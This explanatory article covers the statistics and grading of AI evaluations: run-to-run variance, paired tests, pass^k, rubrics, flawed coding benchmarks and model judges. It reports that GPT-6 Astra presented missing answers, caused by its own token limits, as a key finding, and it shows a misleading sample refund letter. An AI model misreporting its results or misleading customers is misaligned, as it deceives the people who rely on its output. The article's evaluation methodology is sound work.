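How precisely a test can measure the failure rate also depends on whether failures always occur on the same emails or vary from run to run. Suppose a consistent assistant always fails on the same tenth of emails and always gets the rest right, while a variable assistant is always right on half of all emails and has an 80% chance of getting each of the others right. Both are right 90% of the time overall. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate.

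The variance of a single result, which measures how widely results scatter, splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of a(x) between emails + average of a(x)(1 − a(x))

The last term is the variation between runs of the same email. If a tester runs n emails K times each, the extra runs average away only that part:

standard error = √( (variance between emails + variance between runs / K) / n )

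| | Consistent assistant | Variable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between emails | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance between runs | 0 | 0.08 |
| Standard error, 100 emails run once | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 emails run 4 times | 3.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 emails run 10 times | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 emails run without limit | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |

Repeated runs improve the estimate for the variable assistant but not for the consistent one, which gives the same result each time. Even for the variable assistant, the same number of runs is better used on new emails. Running a thousand different emails once each would bring the standard error below 1 point for both assistants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this in practice on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three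 times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of requests mainly to cover more questions. Repetition makes more sense when cases are scarce, or when a person needs half an hour to work out the right answer to each one.

A tester can also tell the two assistants apart by running every email twice. The two results would always match for the consistent assistant and would differ on 16% of emails for the variable one. The owner of the consistent assistant can then look for what its failures have in common, perhaps a gap in the system prompt. The owner of the variable assistant has to make it more consistent on emails that it already gets right most of the time.

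Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero during testing to remove the variation between runs. Miller's example is a true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it was more likely to give before, so each probability of a correct answer becomes 0 or 1. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The score from one run of each question is therefore as noisy as before, and repeating the runs no longer reduces the noise. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, in which case the result doesn't describe the tool customers will use.

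How much error to report also depends on what the score is meant to describe. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish performance on a fixed set of tasks from performance on the population those tasks came from. With enough runs, a tester can measure the score on the fixed set as precisely as they like, but they will still be uncertain about performance on the tasks nobody tried. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, also splits the variance in this way.

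Some published error bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test tasks. A tester who ran the consistent assistant ten times on the same 100 emails would get the same score each time and might report a standard error of zero, when the true figure is 3 points. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of those tasks. Wang (2025) calls this use of reruns incorrect in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of harness, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs. The ranking alone is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than its neighbour, although comparing the two task by task might still separate them.

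### Comparing two versions

Owners often care less about the failure rate itself than about whether a change has made it worse. Suppose that the shop has edited its system prompt and wants to be able to notice if the success rate has dropped from 90% to 87%. If it tests the two versions on separate samples of emails, it needs this many for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

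The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, so it will detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. The last term is the size of the drop, and because it is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many emails. With only 100 emails per version, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points, so a drop of 3 points could not be reliably distinguished from chance variation.

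Miller recommends a paired comparison, which means running both versions on the same emails and analysing the difference for each one. Emails that both versions get right or both get wrong have a difference of zero, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard emails. If the new prompt breaks 4 emails in 100 and fixes 1, the variance of the differences is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.049, and about 430 emails are enough. If it breaks 9 and fixes 6, the net drop is still 3 points, but the shop needs about 1,300 emails. Pairing therefore reduces the number of emails needed most when the two versions behave alike, as they probably do after a small edit.

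In Miller's example, which uses assumed variances, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000, but many agent benchmarks have far fewer.

Wang measured how much pairing helps on real evaluations, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing removed much of the variation between questions, which Wang calls data noise. Most of the remaining noise was variation between runs, or prediction noise. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the tester neither pairs the results nor averages over repeated runs. Doing either lowers the threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

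Messing's finding that repeated runs are mostly wasted applies to estimating a single score, for which differences between questions usually matter most. In a paired comparison those differences largely cancel, so repeated runs can help more. If both versions of the shop's prompt produced something like the variable assistant and tended to fail on the same emails, the shop would need about 1,400 emails to detect a drop of 3 points with one run each, but only about 140 with ten runs each. The total number of runs is the same, but somebody has to find and label far fewer emails.

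Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one run per question, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For the shop's question, this cuts the 1,770 emails to between 800 and 1,000. All of Wang's data comes from tests with definite right answers, so the rule may not hold for scores of tone or helpfulness. Wang also found that at a low temperature, differences between questions could still account for most of the variation after pairing, which would make extra runs less useful.

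The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that anyone who reports "no change" should also report how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan considers a study in which a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the unpaired formula, a study would need about 4,050 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A test with a few hundred questions would probably miss this increase, even though the rate more than doubles.

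### Related cases and missing sources of error

All these formulas assume independent cases. Testers often break that assumption because the easiest way to get more cases is to vary old ones. If the shop takes 50 emails and writes each in ten ways, it has 500 test cases but only 50 underlying situations. An assistant that misunderstands a situation will probably fail several rewordings of it.

With m cases in each group and a correlation r between their results, n cases carry about as much information as

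n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 500 emails are worth about 91, and the standard error on a score of 90% is 3.1 points instead of 1.3. If the rewordings always pass or fail together, the 500 are worth only 50. The rule of three suffers in the same way: 300 clean runs on 30 situations may show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same kind of adjustment nearly doubled it on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction can't be known without looking at the data. Kaplan's test has six paraphrases of each question and treats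 the question, rather than the paraphrase, as the independent unit.

Even a correct calculation of uncertainty can leave out whole sources of variation. Messing studied evaluations scored by a language model and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in applications concerning safety and political ideology. The real uncertainty was about two to three times what an ordinary report would show. The usual method treats the scoring model and the wording of its instructions as fixed, although other reasonable choices would have produced different scores.

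Adding cases doesn't fix this, because every case shares the same choice of scorer and prompt. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, Messing found that 95% intervals from a single scorer and prompt came reasonably close to their stated coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around a slightly wrong value. Messing's target was an average over three scorers and five prompts. A different panel would have given somewhat different figures, but the mechanism is general.

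The problem is smaller where the answers are clear-cut. On MMLU, which needs no scoring model, the wording of the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and the simplest intervals contained the true value at least 91% of the time. For the refund assistant, the ordinary formulas are probably adequate for the decision, which somebody can check against the policy, but much too optimistic for the quality of the letter.

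### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some benchmarks run each task several times and measure how often an agent succeeds in at least one of k tries (pass@k) or in all k (pass^k). If an assistant has a 90% chance of handling any given email correctly, at least one of eight tries at that email will almost certainly succeed, but all eight will succeed only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

The 43% applies only if every email is equally difficult and, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, the runs are independent. The consistent assistant succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of emails, and the variable one does so on 58%. With independent runs, 43% is the lowest possible figure for any tool with an average of 90%, because the average of a(x)⁸ can't be smaller than the eighth power of the average of a(x). The success rate in all k runs therefore distinguishes the two assistants even though their averages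 are the same.

Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and updates a database. To estimate it for one task, they calculated the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, that fraction is 35% for groups of eight. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power instead gives 43%. This second method overestimates on average, because chance errors in the observed rate don't cancel when it is raised to a power. Published figures use both methods, so comparing them requires checking which one was used.

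Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. They counted an attempt as a success only if it left exactly the right entries in the database. For 30 tasks they also checked the final message. The results for four of their models show how little an average can reveal.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Passed in some runs | Passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
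| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are too close for the test to separate, but the number of tasks passed in every run was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. Like the consistent assistant, GPT-6 Astra never completes many of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 completes nearly every task at least occasionally. The simulated customers' wording also varied between runs, so the figures combine sensitivity to wording with variation on identical input. Even a task passed in all 20 runs may not be safe, since the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

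Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three tries rather than at least one.

In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues reported that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, even as models became more capable. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, and their overall measure covered tolerance of faults and whether an agent's confidence matched its results, as well as consistency. The figures from Li and colleagues suggest that consistency, at least, has since improved in some models. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average score than the older GPT-5.4 but passed 231 tasks in every run, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4, so average score and consistency need to be measured separately.

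The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. Success in at least one of k tries matters when something can pick out the good attempt, as when a program's tests identify the version of the code that works. Most of the shop's customers write once, and the shop can't send them eight letters in the hope that one is right, so the average is the right figure for them. Success in all k runs matters if many customers send much the same request and the shop has to treat them alike, or if a job consists of k similar steps and one mistake ruins it.

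### What testing cannot show

A confidence interval covers only the chance variation in drawing cases from the population the tester sampled. Suppose the assistant never fails on clear emails and fails on 20% of ambiguous ones. If 5% of last summer's emails were ambiguous, a large test on them would find a failure rate of 1%. After Christmas, when people return presents that somebody else bought and opened, 25% might be ambiguous, and the failure rate would be 5%. As Milletarì and Kundu say of test sets in general, running the same cases more often can't correct an unrepresentative mix. The shop could recalculate the total for January only if it had thought beforehand to record separate rates for clear and ambiguous emails.

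Public benchmarks are even less like any one shop's emails. Li and colleagues say that their tasks don't reproduce the mix of requests at any particular company. Their simulated customers also cooperate, keep to one goal and aren't designed to misremember facts, so they don't represent everyone who writes to an online shop.

Testing also can't show very low failure rates. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

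Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that somebody who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting as long again. The same holds for counted runs. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the outset, then after n runs without a failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. So 300 correct replies give roughly a 50% chance of another 300. This is compatible with being 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because even a rate of 0.25% would produce at least one failure in about half of all sets of 300 replies.

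This limit applies equally to both versions of the refund assistant. But the shop can also check the hand-written version by reading the code, testing every combination of delay and condition, or proving a property for all inputs. These methods can support claims that no feasible number of tests on randomly chosen emails could. They help less with large conventional programs, the kind Butler and Finelli had in mind, because nobody can read all of the code or prove it correct.

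So far, there are few alternatives to judging the language model itself by counting its failures in tests. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, writes that systems which sample from probabilistic models carry no guarantee of correctness by default. A shop may not need a guarantee if a wrong decision means losing 30 euros and having to apologize. It may be enough to show that the failure rate is probably below 1%, which can be done by checking 300 emails. If the shop needs to be certain that no refund above 200 euros goes out without approval, a line of ordinary code in the harness can enforce that rule, whereas testing more emails can't provide that certainty.

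## When no automatic check can say whether an output is right

Before a shop can count its assistant's bad replies, someone or something has to decide which replies are bad. The programmer could work out every expected decision for the hand-written refund rule. Testers have long known that for some programs nobody can do this, which they call the oracle problem.

### Programs without an oracle

*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) questioned the usual assumption that a tester can tell whether an output is right. Weyuker called a program non-testable if there is no way to check its output (an oracle), or if using one would take an impractical amount of effort. Scientific programs often calculate an answer that nobody knows yet, and other programs print more output than anyone could check. Weyuker also included programs whose testers misunderstand what the program should do and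 so approve wrong outputs.

In these cases, testers can still write a second program independently and compare the results, try simple inputs whose answers they know, or rule out answers that are clearly impossible. The refund assistant's decisions suit the first method. If a person records the delivery date and the item's condition for each test email, the hand-written rule can calculate the right decision, and ordinary code can compare it with the assistant's.

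Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed the sources of oracles, which are ways to tell whether a program's output is right. The tester may have a specification, or may derive an oracle from an older version of the program or from known relations between outputs, as in metamorphic testing. A crash is a failure in almost any program, so detecting one requires no specification. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output, and research on this case aims to reduce that person's work.

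The oracle problem is therefore much older than language models. But language models bring it into everyday software, because people often use them to write things nobody could specify exactly beforehand.

### Two letters that pass the same checks

Suppose a customer writes on day 12 about an opened item that cost 40 euros. The policy allows store credit, and the assistant might write either of these replies:

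- **Reply A:** "Because you have opened the item, we can offer 40 euros in store credit but not a refund to your card. The credit will be in your shop account by Friday."
- **Reply B:** "Good news! We've approved your return, and the full 40 euros will be in your account by Friday."

Both replies follow the policy. In both cases the harness issues 40 euros of store credit, which reaches the customer's shop account by Friday. Every statement in reply B is therefore true, but many customers would take "your account" to mean their bank account and find out on Friday that they can only spend the money at the shop.

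A program that checks the decision, the amount and the date would pass both letters. The developer could also require the words "store credit", which would reject reply B. But that check would still pass an even more misleading letter: "We normally give store credit for opened items. In your case, the full 40 euros will be in your account by Friday." It would also reject an honest letter that offered "a voucher for our shop".

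The policy doesn't forbid misleading letters, and nobody needed it to when there were only three templates to approve. Now the requirement that letters not mislead has to be explicit enough for someone to apply it to letters that haven't been written yet.

A letter also has several qualities at once, and adding them up can hide a serious fault. A grader might give these marks out of five:

| Quality | Reply A | Reply B |
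|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 5 | 5 |
| Does not mislead | 5 | 1 |
| Friendly tone | 2 | 5 |
| Brevity | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 16 |

Reply B wins, although no responsible shop would send it. The shop could require every reply to be honest, however well it scores otherwise. But someone has to decide which qualities to require, and they can't work that out from the replies alone.

### How graders turn judgements into data

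A rubric breaks a broad question such as "Is this a good letter?" into specific ones. The question "Would a customer know from this letter alone whether the money goes to their card or to a shop account?" depends much less on the grader's taste than "Is it clear?" does, and the answer for reply B is no. Some evaluations of professional work use a separate rubric for each case, since a good legal memo and a good diagnosis have little in common.

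In a pairwise comparison, graders see two replies and pick the better one, which many people find easier than giving a mark out of five. Statisticians often convert the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two replies. If graders prefer reply A three times out of four, A's score is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than B's. This method works well for choosing between two system prompts, but the scores are only relative, so one reply still scores higher even if both mislead the customer.

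The choice of graders matters too. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that testing may have to involve experts in the tool's subject as well as software testers. For the shop, this would be someone who knows the refund policy. But an employee who knows that "your account" always means the shop account may be the least likely to notice that customers will misread it.

To find out whether a rubric works, two people can grade the same letters separately. The share on which they agree can be misleading, because two graders who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

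κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader kept their own acceptance rate but chose which letters to accept at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares two sets of 100 letters.

| | Mostly good letters | Mixed letters |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders accept | 80 | 45 |
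| Only the first accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 5 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the first set, one grader accepts 90 letters and the other 85, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. The graders agree on 85% of the letters in both sets, but kappa is less than half as high in the first. The low figure is informative for a shop that is looking for bad letters, although some statisticians object that it penalises graders merely because bad letters are rare. Both graders rejected only five of the 20 letters in the first set that at least one of them rejected. The shop's estimate of its failure rate could be 10% or 15%, depending on which grader it relied on.

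High agreement doesn't show that the graders are right, either. If both overlook the ambiguity in "your account", both will accept letters like reply B, which is the mistake Weyuker warned about.

### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people may not be able to settle a rubric before they start grading, though that would be the ideal order. They watched nine practitioners use a program that helped them write criteria for a language model's output and grade examples. The participants needed criteria to grade the examples, but often discovered them in the process. Some added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. The researchers called this criteria drift.

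Nine people are too few to show how common or how large the effect is. Drawing on their experience of building such tools, Dobslaw and colleagues similarly report that developers often start with only a vague idea of what to test, and that the tests and the tool then change together. This supports the idea of criteria drift but doesn't measure it. In the 2025 version of their paper, they also found that testing frameworks let people label outputs but had no way for human and model graders to refine their judgements together over several rounds.

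Criteria drift can look like a change in the tool. Suppose a grader rejects 5 letters in 100 in March. In April, a customer complains about a letter like reply B, and the grader starts rejecting letters that don't say where the money will go. If 4 of the letters accepted in March had this fault, a similar batch in April will have a failure rate of 9% instead of 5%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The shop can avoid this confusion by regrading the March letters under the new rubric. It can also mix a few old letters into each new batch, without telling the grader, to see whether the verdicts on them have changed.

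Customers of conventional software also change their minds once they see it working. But a programmer can permanently fix the wording that drew a complaint by revising the template, while a language model may phrase its next letter in a way that raises a question nobody has considered.

Graders may also disagree, either because one of them has made a mistake or because they have different standards. A majority vote can correct for mistakes, but it can't settle which standard is right. If five graders each make independent mistakes on 10% of letters, the majority is wrong on only about 0.9%. But if three of them think a letter must state where the money goes and two think customers can work it out, the result depends on who is on the panel, and replacing one grader could reverse it.

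To find out why two graders disagree, the shop can show both of them the disputed phrase. A grader who missed it will usually change the verdict, while one with a different standard will defend the original verdict. The shop can also ask a grader to judge the same letter again a month later, because people who contradict themselves aren't applying a fixed standard. If the graders do have different standards, the shop's owner has to choose one. That choice becomes part of the specification, and the failure rate has no definite meaning until the owner makes it.

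### Checking an output without trusting the tool

Some outputs can be checked without this kind of judgement. Lean's proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether a professor or a language model wrote it, and regardless of how many attempts failed before it.

In 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed a computer-checkable version written in Lean, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Mathematicians would normally have to read those pages before accepting the result. With the Lean version, a computer can check the reasoning instead, and anyone who has the files can repeat the check.

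Checking a proof verifies that proof, not the model that produced it. The model's next proof might be wrong, so it would need its own check. But users with a reliable checker can tolerate a very unreliable model. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, they will need about 100 attempts on average to get a correct proof, and the checker will reject the failed ones.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong outputs gives much less protection. Suppose the tool is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right output and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then

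share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a checker never accepts a wrong output, every output it accepts is right, however often the tool fails. But suppose it accepts all correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Then about 12% of accepted outputs are wrong if the tool is right 60% of the time, and about 64% are wrong if the tool is right 10% of the time. Users of an imperfect checker therefore still need to know the tool's failure rate.

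Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, and its f for that check is close to zero, apart from bugs such as the one Openwall reported in 2026. As the seL4 project's warning implies, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended requirement. A programmer could prove that the refund code approves every unopened item returned in fewer than 30 days. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't cover day 30, when the customer is also entitled to a refund.

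For Yang–Mills theory, this remaining check takes expertise. The best-known open question about the theory was whether it exists as well-defined mathematics and whether its lightest particle has a positive mass. A formal version has to define what counts as such a theory, and if the definition is too weak, Lean could certify a theorem that physicists wouldn't recognise as the answer. Physicists can judge the definitions, though they can add little to Lean's check of the logic. The fact that OpenAI chose the physicists therefore matters more for what the theorem means than for whether the proof is valid.

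### Code that passes its tests

Tests provide an automatic check for code too, but they can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for coding models, have both faults. The benchmark consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes the tests. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its write-up, *SWE-bench Verified*.

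A project might reject a patch that passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code, and these four didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem.

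Whether to adjust the AI approval rate depends on why experts disagree. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. If they rejected the other 32% by random error, they would also have wrongly rejected many good AI patches, so it makes sense to divide the AI approval rate by 0.68. On that basis, the models' scores from maintainers were 24 percentage points below their test scores. But if the maintainers were applying a stricter standard than their predecessors, the human patches fell short of that standard, so no correction is needed and the gap is 35 points.

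The maintainers' other ratings suggest that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptance. But the gap doesn't disappear when patches at least 80% of the way there count as successes.

This comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their patches. Newer models may also write code that maintainers like better, so the measured size of the gap is probably out of date. But a model can still pass the tests without meeting a project's standards for readable code, because the tests don't measure readability.

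Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

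The other reason was that some of the problems and their solutions were in the models' training data. A test can then correctly show that a patch works, but the result is poor evidence of how well the tool would handle a new problem.

The maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. The two results are compatible because OpenAI examined the tests, while the maintainers examined particular patches. A test that could reject good solutions may still have rejected a bad patch. OpenAI also chose the tasks that gave models the most trouble.

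OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so at least a tenth of the tasks must have been both broken and passed.

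The audit itself needed human judgement. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They marked 249 as broken, while a second review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that covered too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the second review in 4.1%. Whether a test covers enough depends on what a complete solution should include, and graders face the same kind of question with letters.

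Benchmarks with errors on this scale aren't unusual. Of the four benchmarks Epoch reviewed most recently, it rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Four more didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

### Grading real work by hand

Developers choose many benchmark tasks because a program can score them. If models are better at such tasks than at others, their scores will overstate what they can do at work. In October 2026, Epoch tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Mantell and Stewart report that each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without help.

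Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they use for human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces. The models may also have met mainly the easier items. Similarly, reply B would score well on a ten-item rubric if only one item asked whether the letter was misleading.

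One mistake shows why a person had to do the grading. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could confirm that the experiment had run and that the percentage was correct, but a reader had to ask why the answers were missing to see that the conclusion was wrong.

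In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a new round of tests in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A company choosing between them on the index alone would have missed a large difference in how much work it would have to redo.

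That difference may not carry over to other companies, because Epoch chose the tasks, set the standard and did the grading. With as few tasks as in October and one attempt at each, chance could also account for part of the 17 points. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The averages therefore reflect work that models can't yet do reliably, and understate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

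Hand grading takes so much expert time that most owners can't repeat it after every change to a tool. A language model may be a biased substitute, since the models in Hong's study ranked their own output above better work by people.

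## Model judges and how far an evaluation score can be trusted

A person who spends two minutes on each letter needs more than 33 hours to grade 1,000. Many developers therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores a tool's output. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgements for five models from 2026.

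The judge works from its own prompt. For the refund assistant, the prompt would contain the customer's email, the shop's policy, the letter and a rubric. It would also include instructions to give a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed form, such as pass or fail, a mark out of ten, or a choice between two letters. Ordinary code picks out the verdict and counts it.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised the use of language models as judges with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Leaving out ties, they found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between two replies, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. They also found that model judges tended to favour longer replies, replies they had written themselves, and replies shown in a particular position.

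### Agreement with experts

On the same benchmark, judges have hardly improved since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, and the best again agreed with people about 85% of the time. Agreement probably can't go much higher because people disagree with each other about which reply they prefer. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o picked it 67% of the time and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%.

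Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5. Much of the difference probably comes from close calls, because their percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two verdicts are equally common.

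Other researchers compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated at 0.59 with those of three experts, whose scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that looked for rubric violations agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. For pairs of research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the same two figures were 68% and 58%, though from only ten pairs.

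These results justify using a judge in place of one more expert of the same kind. They are weaker evidence that the judge is right, because the experts agreed with each other on only 58% of pairs. The averages can also hide a weakness on a single quality. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts on every quality except soundness, which was also the one the experts agreed on least.

Model judges do better on simple questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) tested a judge on cases where two people had chosen the same label. The judge agreed with them in 84% to 96% of cases for most labels, but in only 44.9% for a label with four possible values. When the researchers merged the four values into two, agreement rose to 85.2%. A shop will therefore get a more reliable answer by asking a judge "Does the letter say whether the money goes to a card or a shop account?" than by asking it to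 rate clarity on a fine scale.

### Verdicts that depend on the wrong things

To test for position bias, a researcher swaps the two replies a judge is comparing and checks whether the verdict changes. Some verdicts change even when a judge gets the same request twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those. After that correction, swapping changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, both older models, but at most 6% for the five models from 2026. Norman and colleagues still found a strong bias in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers can correct for this by asking in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie.

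Model judges' old preference for long replies has also faded. Across all 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between a reply's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011. Lukassen and colleagues padded replies and found that the 2026 models penalised the padding, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer. Correcting scores for a preference for length could now make them less accurate.

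Rewriting a reply to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed the 2026 models' verdicts about as much as it had changed the older models' verdicts. The rewriting may also have made some replies less clear, and nobody has checked with human graders, so some of the changed verdicts may have been justified. For the refund assistant, asking the judge separately whether the decision is clear would at least keep a warm tone from making up for a confusing letter.

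A judge's preference for its own output is harder to measure, because that output may be better. Lack of skill can also look like favouritism. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong will often miss the mistake when judging its own answer, but it might miss the same mistake in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how each judge treated its own answers with how it treated answers from similarly capable models. This removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on a mathematics test and 68% on a test of truthfulness. Seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference on MMLU. Using a different judge helps only if it is different enough from the model being judged, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

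### Asking the same judge again

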